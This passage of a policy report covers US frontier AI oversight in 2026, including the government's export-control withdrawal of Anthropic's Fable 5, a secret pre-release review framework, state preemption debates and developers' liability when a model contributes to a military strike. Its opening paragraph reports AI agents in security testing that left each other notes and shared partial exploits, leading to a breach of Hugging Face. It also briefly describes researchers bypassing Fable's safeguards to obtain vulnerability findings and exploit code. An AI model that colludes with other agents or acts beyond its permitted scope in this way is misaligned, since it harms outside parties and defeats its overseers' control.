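A review shortly before launch can miss dangers that arise earlier, though. In May, AI agents working on security tests with an unreleased OpenAI model began leaving each other notes and sharing partial exploits. OpenAI's researchers later traced a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to this behaviour. The danger arose at OpenAI well before officials would have begun their 30-day review.

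### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both are the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

On June 12, Anthropic received a US government directive barring every foreign national from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban applied both inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export rules have long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone,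 including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

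Anthropic had an interest in making the problem look small, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check the result. The government didn't withdraw any of those other models afterward, which also fits Anthropic's claim.

Officials may have imposed the ban mainly to buy time. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an Axios report that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to delay the release. An official told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. On that account, the Amazon report was only the occasion for the ban. Transformer argues that officials chose export controls knowing that Anthropic would have to cut off everyone. This is plausible, since few online services can check nationality, but unproven.

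According to InfoQ (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

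The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The company promised designated agencies earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. It also promised staff, computing capacity for government testing and faster warnings about misuse. Some of these commitments continued work that predated the ban. But in less than three weeks, the government obtained a promise of broad early access from a company that had refused the Pentagon's terms in February.

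The ban treated allies and adversaries alike. British government testers had spent weeks helping Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards before its release, but three days after the launch the directive barred all foreign nationals from using it. On June 26 officials cleared Mythos 5 for some organisations, all of them American, and four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. Britain's institute was testing Mythos 5 in July, so at least one ally regained access fairly quickly. Fable returned to users worldwide on July 1, but any foreign hospital or bank that had built on it now knew that Washington could cut off its access without warning.

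### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it instead gave the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. According to Stratfor, OpenAI said it didn't want this to become the "long-term default". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch, as quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

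Until then it was unclear whether the government would treat other developers as it had Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thinks the GPT-5.6 case settled the matter. It partly did, since the government held back OpenAI's model despite having good relations with the company. But a request before launch delayed OpenAI's model by about two weeks, whereas an order to Anthropic removed a product its customers were already using. OpenAI may have received gentler treatment because of its better relations with the government. Equally, it may have agreed to wait because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

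### The unpublished August framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework on August 1 and presented it on August 4 to a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from anonymous sources in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

According to those sources, a covered model must be closed, meaning the developer hasn't published its weights. It must also have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose a national security risk, but the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, the developer's employees have limited access to it, and detailed logs record who uses it. Several officials, rather than a single agency, share the review. The government encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready to launch.

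The framework exempts open models and contains a clause against restricting them after release. Open models can't be recalled once people have copied them, so review before release is more valuable for them than for closed models. The exemption also covers the Chinese open models that worry US officials, although a voluntary American scheme probably wouldn't have covered them anyway. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* explains that officials can still use procurement bans and trade restrictions against the Chinese models.

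The order classifies the threshold but not the framework. Asked why officials wouldn't publish the framework, one said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that companies at the August briefing couldn't scan or photograph the document. They have to rely on memory to follow its rules.

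The government has also withheld the list of participating companies, its legal basis for the scheme and its criteria for choosing trusted partners. De Mooy says roughly 100 organisations have early access. In June officials told the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, to stop publishing its reviews of models while they implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) announces a lawsuit, filed on September 1, to obtain the framework and related records. The framework was still secret in October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) listed what remained unknown, including whether developers may share covered models with foreign governments.

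Some of this secrecy is hard to justify. De Mooy notes that export rules for encryption and computer hardware have long used published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government has kept its testing methods secret. Officials could do the same for AI by announcing which capabilities trigger a review, but not how they test for them.

### Licensing in practice

A licensing system requires a company to get permission before selling a product and penalizes it for selling without permission. The June order requires no permission. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report carried by ChinaTechNews, reports that a White House official denied that the administration approves releases. But when Fable returned, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it,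 as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the programme as an involuntary licensing regime and cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. The argument is convincing for those two cases. The government asked Anthropic to delay a release, Anthropic declined, and its product was unavailable within days. OpenAI agreed to the next request. A developer that knows this will treat an invitation to submit its model almost as an order, regardless of the wording of section 3(c).

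However, the system covers much less than a general licensing law would. Open models and less advanced closed ones fall outside it, and a developer can still legally launch without submitting anything. To stop a launch, officials would have to use export controls or some other power again. No court has tested whether export law reaches this far, and Anthropic complied last time without suing. Commerce has advised in the past that selling access to computing over the internet isn't by itself an export, which would help a developer whose weights never leave its American servers. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from ordinary court review.

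The summer's restrictions amounted to licensing for the most advanced closed models, without the usual protections for the applicant. De Mooy suggests that these protections include a fixed deadline after which the developer may release, written reasons for any restriction, and an appeal to a different authority. She also wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it has reviewed and how long the reviews took. Without such figures, it is hard to know how often officials have delayed a release since July.

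### What closeness to the state can change

A developer that attends a government briefing learns early what officials will want and can decide how to test a model before training ends, while a rival that wasn't invited has to guess. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports worries that companies left out of the August briefing may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. Those companies could then miss the government's informal approval, which some customers may come to expect.

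Developers can also influence the rules. The order directs officials to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no one else. Companies received a draft and sent back edits. No outsiders have seen them, so we can't tell whether the edits weakened the thresholds or only fixed technical mistakes.

Taking part in writing the rules evidently didn't protect Anthropic from officials who could act outside them. The company says it worked closely with the government for ten weeks on the approach reflected in the June order, while it was suing the Pentagon. It still became the first target of the export controls.

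National security work can bring exemptions too. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If American rules did the same, a developer could test a risky capability in a military version before offering it to the public. Reports about the August framework mention no such exemption. The NSA may have a conflict of interest as a gatekeeper, since it was reportedly starting to use Anthropic's Mythos in April. An agency that wants a powerful hacking tool for itself could have reasons to delay the public version or to overlook a supplier's faults. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants frontier AI overseen by a civilian agency that is "not buried inside the national security apparatus".

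The government can use the same closeness to make demands of developers. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, worries that officials could secretly require changes to a model's political content before allowing its release, or give one party early access before an election. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but the concern is reasonable because outsiders would not easily find out.

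### Preemption and the FRONTIER Act

Large developers have wanted the federal government to replace state AI laws, including California's and New York's rules for frontier models, with a single national standard. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The administration then tried to limit state regulation without Congress.

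In December 2025 Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and cutting off some federal broadband money from states whose laws officials considered onerous. The White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" to Congress in March 2026. On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the Electronic Privacy Information Center's argument that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state laws this way. The group is probably right about the president, since preemption generally requires a valid federal law or regulation.

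Pressure can lead a state to change its law even without federal preemption. xAI sued Colorado over its rules on algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department intervened in the case, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker version based largely on notices to consumers. A month later, the department also backed xAI in the Southaven pollution case. The two interventions look like favour towards a military supplier, but the Colorado case is weaker evidence of this than the Southaven one because the task force's sole job is to challenge state AI laws.

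The leading proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on July 23 with Trahan as a cosponsor. It would require developers to publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. These duties depend on the developer's size, and the largest developers would face most of the oversight, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have preempted some state laws for three years.

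As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States would keep their general laws, protections for children, purchasing rules and rules for companies that use AI. On November 19, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does.

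For example, New York requires frontier developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. If Congress chose 15 days, the bill as introduced would override New York's deadline, but Trahan's version would preserve it. Deadlines are easy to compare, but it would be much harder to decide whether a state law with stricter audits and weaker reporting was "more protective" overall, and developers would probably dispute that in court.

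As of November 29, 2026, Congress had passed no law preempting state AI regulation. Democrats take control of the House in January, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that agreement was still hard to reach and that Trump still opposed regulation. Trahan's version would give developers less of what they want because they would still have to follow the strictest state law.

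### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), add that the industry must have intended this and worked for it. By that definition, a rule can help a large company without being captured, since many good rules are easier for large companies to follow than for small ones.

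Heath makes a strong case for suspicion in Just Security. He argues that leading developers can use their contacts to influence how the government uses its discretion, become its "trusted partners" and use that status to hold off competitors. They might therefore prefer informal deals to a law that treats everyone equally. His account is consistent with the private briefing and the edited draft.

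Regulatory capture explains the developers' later behaviour less well. Axios' *Scoop: Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were pressing for a codified review process because they disliked case-by-case decisions. By late June, some people in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Perhaps insiders like official discretion only until officials use it against them. The exemption for open models also helps some of the leaders' competitors, which would be odd if the leaders had captured the process. However, Nolan reports that smaller developers fear customers will prefer closed models that the government has checked.

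In November Amodei proposed a much stricter system in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block dangerous training runs. A developer that built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. In December, *AI leaders beg*, an Axios article, reported that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture".

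Sacks has a point about costs. If outside testing and resident evaluators cost $20 million a year, that would be trivial for Anthropic but would take a fifth of a smaller developer's $100 million in revenue. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, and companies that agree to slow down together can save a lot of money on chips. But the waiting period would first delay whichever company was ahead, which might well be Anthropic. It is also strange for a company seeking shelter from competition to offer new powers to a government that has already blacklisted it and taken its best models off the market. Amodei may think a clear law would be safer for Anthropic than the discretion officials have now. That motive would be self-interested, but the law wouldn't be regulatory capture if it also protected the public.

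AI developers and their executives also fund opposing sides of the debate over AI regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to their disclosures. For Anthropic, that was roughly four times as much as the year before. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict state AI laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's frontier AI law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

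A better way to judge a developer's sincerity is by what it supports against its own interests. Anthropic endorsed California's frontier AI law in 2025, while much of the industry was trying to stop states from regulating at all. On the day it lost Fable, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set by statute. Both are decent evidence of sincerity, although the California law added fairly little burden for a company that already published similar information. A developer would look more suspicious if it backed a federal standard mainly because it erased stronger state laws, or supported tests that only its own products could pass. Large fixed costs for small, low-risk companies would also suggest regulatory capture, and the FRONTIER Act's tiers are meant to avoid those costs.

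The companies' edits to the August framework would reveal more than any of their public statements. They would show whether a developer that publicly called for strict testing had privately asked officials to loosen the threshold. Protect Democracy's request covers the framework and the names of the companies involved, so even a successful lawsuit may not make the edits public.

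## Who is liable when a model is used in war

Government review before a model's release doesn't settle who is liable when the model contributes to a death. Suppose a developer sells its general-purpose model to the Pentagon, and an analyst asks the model to summarise years of intelligence about a building. An old file lists the building as a barracks. A newer one shows that it has become a clinic, but the model mixes up the dates and reports that the building is still a barracks. An officer approves a strike that kills 40 civilians. Their families sue the developer in an American court, arguing that the company knew its model confused dates and sold it anyway.

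The case is hypothetical, but *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) notes that the military was reportedly using Claude in operations in Iran in March 2026. The families would probably lose, though their chances improved in April, when the Supreme Court removed one of the main protections for battlefield contractors.

### Why the families would sue the developer

The families would sue the developer largely because they can't sue the government. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for some of its employees' mistakes, but it excludes claims that arise from combat in wartime and claims that arise in a foreign country.

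The developer doesn't share that immunity. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against GEO Group, which runs immigration detention centres. Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case* quotes the ruling: "Sovereign immunity belongs alone to the government". A contractor that followed government instructions has a defence, but if a judge rejects it before trial, the contractor can't appeal until the case is over (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable*, 2026). A developer with a good argument might still spend years handing over test results and training records, which would give it a reason to settle.

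Foreign victims have lost their most direct way to sue in American courts. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners sue over violations of international law. In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), members of the Falun Gong religious movement accused Cisco of building surveillance technology that helped China persecute them. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) summarises the Supreme Court's 6–3 ruling that courts can't create new claims under the statute. Two months later, an appeals court threw out a $42 million verdict against the military contractor CACI, which a jury had found liable for conspiring to torture three detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. The judges held that *Cisco* barred the claims, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026).

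That leaves ordinary negligence and product liability law. Some American courts apply the law of the place where the injury happened, so a judge in South Carolina might have to work out what Iranian law requires of a software company.

The families would have one advantage in some states, where a defendant that shares the blame can owe all the compensation. If a jury found the military 80% responsible and the developer 20%, the developer could owe the whole amount, because the military can't be made to pay.

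### The contractor defence

The contractor defence protects a company that builds what the government told it to build. It comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter copilot who drowned after a crash. His family argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward. The Supreme Court held that federal law displaces a state's liability rules for the design of military equipment when three conditions hold:

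1. The United States approved "reasonably precise specifications".
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

The government can't normally be sued for choosing a design. If its suppliers could be sued over that design, they would raise their prices and the government would end up paying anyway.

It will be hard to show that a general-purpose model trained before the contract meets the first condition, because the government didn't choose the training data or approve the resulting weights. The Supreme Court has said that the defence generally doesn't cover off-the-shelf products or defects that the specifications don't address. In its example, a contract for an air conditioner specifies only the cooling capacity, so the manufacturer can meet the contract and still include whatever safety feature state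 law requires.

Suppose the Pentagon's contract requires the model to identify buildings correctly in 95% of test cases, and it scores 96%. The developer could argue that the government accepted some errors and that misidentifying the clinic was one of them. The families would reply that the developer could have met the 95% target and also fixed a fault it knew about. The families seem to have the better argument, because the contract did not prevent the developer from taking more care.

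A government-tuned version comes closer to meeting the condition, but only for the features that officials specified. For example, the public model might be built not to label a building as a military target without two recent sources, and the Pentagon might order the developer to remove that rule. If the families blame the missing rule, the developer is in much the same position as the helicopter maker, but if they blame the confusion over dates, the tuning doesn't help the developer, because nobody in the government asked for that flaw.

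Koesters and Lemons argue in *The Dual-Use AI Boom* that the other two conditions are also harder to meet for AI. A model gives the right answer only some of the time, so whether it meets a specification is less clear than whether a hatch opens outward. The developer also usually knows more than the customer about how the model fails, so it has more to warn about.

The duty to warn covers only dangers known to the supplier, which gives developers a slight incentive not to look for others. This matters because the tests that decide whether a model is safe enough to sell leave out military decision support, according to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026). But relying on ignorance is risky, because if the defence fails for another reason, a jury may consider it careless to sell a model for war without testing it for that use. Overstating the model's accuracy is also risky because, as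 Koesters and Lemons point out, whistleblowers can sue contractors that mislead the government about things like error rates. A frank written warning is probably the least expensive legal protection a developer can get.

### Claims that arise from combat

Until April 2026 the developer could have argued more broadly that state law does not apply on a battlefield. It would have relied on *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), in which Iraqis sued two contractors over abuse at Abu Ghraib. The D.C. Circuit held that federal law preempts a claim if the contractor was integrated into combat activities and the military kept command. A contractor didn't have to show that anyone had ordered the abuse. This defense might well have covered the developer of a model running inside the military's targeting software.

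The Supreme Court rejected that rule 6–3 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026). In 2016, an Afghan employee of a Fluor subcontractor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield, killing five people. The Army mainly blamed Fluor, which had failed to escort the man and had let him borrow tools he used to build the bomb. Winston Hencely, a soldier whose skull was fractured in the blast, sued Fluor for negligence. Justice Thomas wrote that the exclusion for combat protects the government's own decisions, and can protect a contractor only when the lawsuit really challenges a military decision. The ruling also overturned similar tests in other appeals courts, including the D.C. Circuit's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor*.

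The families therefore have a stronger case if they argue that the developer trained its model badly, because *Hencely* helps them when they challenge the developer's own work. They will probably lose if they argue that no language model should help to choose targets, since that challenges the military's decision to use one.

The comparison with Fluor isn't perfect, because Fluor allegedly broke its instructions, while the developer may have followed all of its own. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), the new test depends on whether the government required or authorised the conduct. The developer could argue that the Pentagon authorised the model when an official approved it for classified networks, but that approval covers security, not the quality of the model's answers.

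In his dissent, Justice Alito pointed out that Fluor planned to defend itself by blaming the military, which wasn't in court to answer. The developer would do the same, arguing that the officer should have checked the newer file, so a jury would end up judging the strike after all. Some judges may refuse to allow that. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit wouldn't hear a lawsuit over an American missile strike on a factory in Sudan, because it considered the decision to strike a political question.

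### Secrets and causation

The best evidence in a lawsuit over a model's use in war would be classified. The government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep that evidence out of court, and a judge may dismiss the whole case if it can't continue safely without it. In 2010 an appeals court ended a lawsuit on those grounds against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary accused of planning flights for the CIA's secret prisoner transfers, although the government wasn't the original defendant.

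Only the government can invoke the state secrets privilege. Officials could therefore use it to protect a supplier they value, or leave an unpopular one to defend itself. A judge has to accept the claim, however, and the Supreme Court has called the privilege "the option of last resort". Still, it is a form of state protection that requires no contract or new law.

The families must also prove that the strike probably wouldn't have happened without the model's error. If two other sources had identified the building as a barracks, the officer might have approved the strike anyway. The developer could blame the officer, the old file or the company that built the targeting software. Blaming the officer might not work, since the developer sold the model knowing that people would rely on it. The families' bigger problem is that the Pentagon holds any logs of the model's output to the analyst.

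### What the statutory shields require

Congress has passed several laws that protect companies doing dangerous work for the country.

| Law | Protection | What has to happen first | Help with the clinic lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 707 of the Defense Production Act | Immunity for acts that result from obeying an order under the Act | The government issues an order and the company complies | Uncertain |
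| Public Law 85-804 | The government pays losses beyond the company's insurance | A senior official approves an indemnity for an "unusually hazardous" risk, and the contract defines that risk | Potentially complete |
| SAFETY Act | A limit on liability, and sometimes a presumption that the contractor defence applies | The Department of Homeland Security approves the technology | Almost certainly none |
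| Price-Anderson Act | Insurance, a shared industry fund and a limit on liability | A nuclear operator buys insurance and joins the fund | None |

Section 707 of the Defense Production Act protects companies from liability for "any act or failure to act resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order. This wording seems broad enough to protect a developer from claims by almost anyone, but the Justice Department argued in a 1995 Supreme Court brief that the section protects a company only from customers whose orders it had to delay to fill a priority order. A federal appeals court had accepted this reading, and the Supreme Court decided the case on other grounds. If the narrow reading is right, section 707 would protect a developer from claims by banking customers who lost computing time, but not from claims over a death to which its model contributed.

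The current administration seems to want a broader reading. In February 2026 President Trump used the Act to secure supplies of glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. Its maker, Bayer, had warned that lawsuits could force it to stop American production, according to Grainews' *Bayer* (2026). The White House's *Promoting the National Defense by Ensuring an Adequate Supply of Elemental Phosphorus* states that it "confers all immunity provided for in section 707". The order also directs officials not to put any domestic producer's survival at risk. Legal Planet (2026), which criticizes the order, argues that its purpose is to free manufacturers from worry about liability, and notes that Roundup claims have already led to more than $11 billion in settlements. The order can't enlarge the statute, so a cancer patient could still argue that section 707 doesn't cover her claim, and AI developers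 will want to know whether a court agrees.

Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, would help the developer most. It lets the government add an indemnity to a defence contract during a declared national emergency, and the United States has been under at least one such emergency for decades. The Pentagon has used the law for missile work and for the anthrax vaccine. The indemnity doesn't cover wilful misconduct by the company's senior managers. To get it, the developer would have to persuade officials that a model's mistakes are unusually hazardous, which might conflict with advertising the model as reliable.

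Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002, after companies hesitated to sell anti-terrorism products that might fail. An approved company has to carry a set amount of insurance, and its liability is capped at that amount. Software can qualify, so a model that screens cargo at an American port could get this protection. But the law only covers claims that arise from acts of terrorism, so it doesn't cover claims from an American military strike.

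The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the liability of nuclear power companies, and some people want a similar law for AI. Private insurers would at first cover only $60 million per plant, so the government promised another $500 million. Today each operator buys as much private insurance as it can, and after a serious accident all operators contribute to a common fund worth many billions of dollars. If damages exceed the fund, Congress decides what to do. The law excludes acts of war, so an AI law copied from it wouldn't cover harm caused by an act of war.

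### Agent Orange and the value of an order

The Wm. T. Thompson Company, one of the manufacturers of Agent Orange, didn't want to make the herbicide, which American forces sprayed in Vietnam. The government used the Defense Production Act to compel production, threatened the company with fines and partly took over its processing plant. The government also knew more about the herbicide's dangers than the company did.

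Veterans later sued the manufacturers over illnesses they blamed on dioxin, a toxic by-product. Hours before the trial in May 1984, the companies agreed to pay $180 million. Thompson's share was about $3.1 million, and Hercules, another manufacturer, paid about $18.8 million. The two spent more than $9 million on their defence, then asked the government to pay them back.

In *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court rejected the argument of Thompson, an Agent Orange manufacturer, that a government that forces a company to make something dangerous implicitly promises to cover the company's resulting liabilities. Federal officials generally can't commit money that Congress hasn't provided, and where Congress does allow indemnities, it has set detailed rules for them. Thompson also couldn't recover under Section 707 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence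 against lawsuits but doesn't promise to reimburse them.

The companies might have owed nothing if they had gone to trial. Nearly 300 veterans stayed out of the settlement and lost, partly because the courts accepted the contractor defence. The courts did so even though the government's orders hadn't mentioned dioxin, an impurity that depended on how each company made one of the ingredients. This is encouraging for AI developers, since a model's errors similarly depend on how the developer trained it. But those rulings came before *Boyle* set out its test, and no court ever found good evidence that Agent Orange had caused the veterans' illnesses.

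A developer that receives an order should therefore try to get an indemnity in writing. It may have little leverage, because it must give a priority order the same terms as comparable orders. If its ordinary customers don't promise to pay its legal losses, the Pentagon can object to doing so. A developer that negotiates voluntarily can refuse to sign without an indemnity.

A developer may still be legally safer acting under orders than by choice. Suppose a developer that sells its standard model to the Pentagon thinks it has a 5% chance each year of losing $1 billion in a lawsuit. Its expected cost is $50 million a year, half the maximum yearly payment under its July 2025 contract. If a detailed order strengthened its defence enough to reduce that chance to 2%, the expected cost would fall by $30 million, to $20 million a year.

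The contractor defence protects a developer better when the government specifies in detail how the model should behave. If the government orders the standard commercial model with no further instructions, the developer's defence is weak. A developer worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to ask for more detailed instructions, which also give officials more control over the model.

### Proposals to limit AI developers' liability

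The most ambitious proposal of 2026 was an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator, introduced on February 4. Under the bill, a frontier developer wouldn't be liable for "critical harms" that its model caused if the developer hadn't caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published certain safety documents. Ordinary negligence would no longer be enough to make it liable. The bill covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026).

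OpenAI supported SB 3444, which PPC Land called a notable change for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. Anthropic backed a rival Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require public safety plans and incident reports, and would make developers liable when their models seriously harm children. Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which opposes the bill, said that 90% of people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. Even allowing for the lopsided answers a group can usually get by wording its own question, 90% is a large majority.

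The official summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) refers to harms "caused by the frontier model", which could include military harms. But the bill might not help the developer much, because a court hearing the clinic case might apply the law of another state or country, and 40 deaths might not count as a critical harm.

Proposals from 2025 have even less to do with war. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models, if the developers publish enough about how the models work. An intelligence analyst probably wouldn't count as such a professional. A California bill, SB 813, proposed a defence in injury lawsuits for developers certified by private safety bodies. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would instead make it easier to sue AI companies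 for defective products.

Congress could more easily protect military suppliers by restoring the rule the Supreme Court rejected in *Hencely*. Justice Thomas wrote that the suit's origin in a war zone "perhaps makes this a good case for Congress to intervene".

### Whether developers should have a shield

The best argument for a liability shield is that some useful suppliers would otherwise stay away. Alito worried that a contractor would have to weigh a commander's needs against what a jury might think years later. Insurers are reluctant to cover war, and they have few past claims to help them price the risks of a new technology. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that contractors would reconsider their prices after *Hencely*. If they charge more, taxpayers will pay for the legal risk even without a shield.

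But there is little sign so far that the risk has deterred AI companies. The Pentagon announced its classified-network agreements with eight of them on May 1, nine days after *Hencely*. The companies may have negotiated undisclosed indemnities, or they may have agreed to the terms before the ruling. Or they may not expect anyone to win a case like this.

A liability shield would also remove one of the few legal reasons for developers to be careful. The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that tort law is the main way frontier AI is governed, because so little regulation applies before a model's release. Tort law is already weak in war. The Pentagon may demand reliable models, and no developer wants to be linked to a child's death, but neither pressure compensates victims.

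If the developer had full immunity, the families would depend on voluntary payments from the Pentagon. In 2019 Congress authorised the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on such payments to civilians it harms. If a full year's money went to the families of the 40 people in the clinic, they would get $75,000 for each person.

An indemnity seems better than immunity because the families could still sue and collect damages if they won. To keep the developer careful, the government could make it pay the first $50 million, say, of any judgment and cover the rest. The Justice Department would probably object, as it did in the Agent Orange case, that the government would then be paying for injuries for which Congress has barred suits against it.

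## Effects on competition among AI developers

If the Pentagon promised to pay one developer's legal losses but not a start-up's, the start-up would have to charge more for the same military work or turn it down. Other forms of state protection can similarly favour one developer over another, and over time they could leave the industry with fewer companies. America's telephone monopoly and its large defence contractors both worked closely with the military, and their histories give some idea of how concentrated the AI industry might become.

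### How state protection could favour a few developers

Before a developer can do classified work, it needs a facility clearance, cleared staff, access to a secure data centre and official approval of its system. A small company pays almost as much for these as a large one. If the total were $50 million, a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $200 million would spend a quarter. Companies that already have clearances gain most, along with cloud companies that can rent out space in classified data centres.

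Vetting Anthropic for clearance took 18 months, and Bowne considers contract law and procurement rules among the biggest obstacles for AI firms that want military work. But the Pentagon can lower these barriers when it wants more suppliers. According to PYMNTS, approval for classified networks used to take 18 months or more and now reportedly takes less than three months. Reflection got an agreement in May 2026, although it had released no model by July. It had raised $2 billion the previous October, and its backers include Nvidia and 1789 Capital, the firm associated with Donald Trump Jr. Newcomers can evidently get in, but Reflection had far more money and better connections than most.

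Suppliers may also learn things that outsiders can't. The July 2025 contracts offered developers test datasets and briefings on military missions, and Grogan argues that any lasting data advantage developers have comes from what they gather through particular deployments. That would help the current suppliers, though probably more in the military market than outside it, because they can't put classified documents into a public model. The amount of feedback is also small. Users of GenAI.mil sent tens of millions of prompts in its first five months, while OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion a day. Military tasks may be unusually informative, but there is no public evidence that they have improved a commercial model.

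The August release framework favours the developers that officials briefed, and loan guarantees or state shareholdings would favour the developers that received them. There is little evidence so far for either effect.

Antitrust officials could also be more lenient with a developer that the Pentagon needs, which would mainly help a large supplier that wanted to buy a rival. The Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reviews defence mergers, but the antitrust lawyers Higbee, Petkoski and colleagues (2019) write that a small Pentagon office can play a key role in the outcome. There is no public case of the Pentagon protecting an AI developer in this way, but it did try to protect the Bell System, AT&T's group of companies, which ran most of America's telephones.

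### The Bell System in two wars
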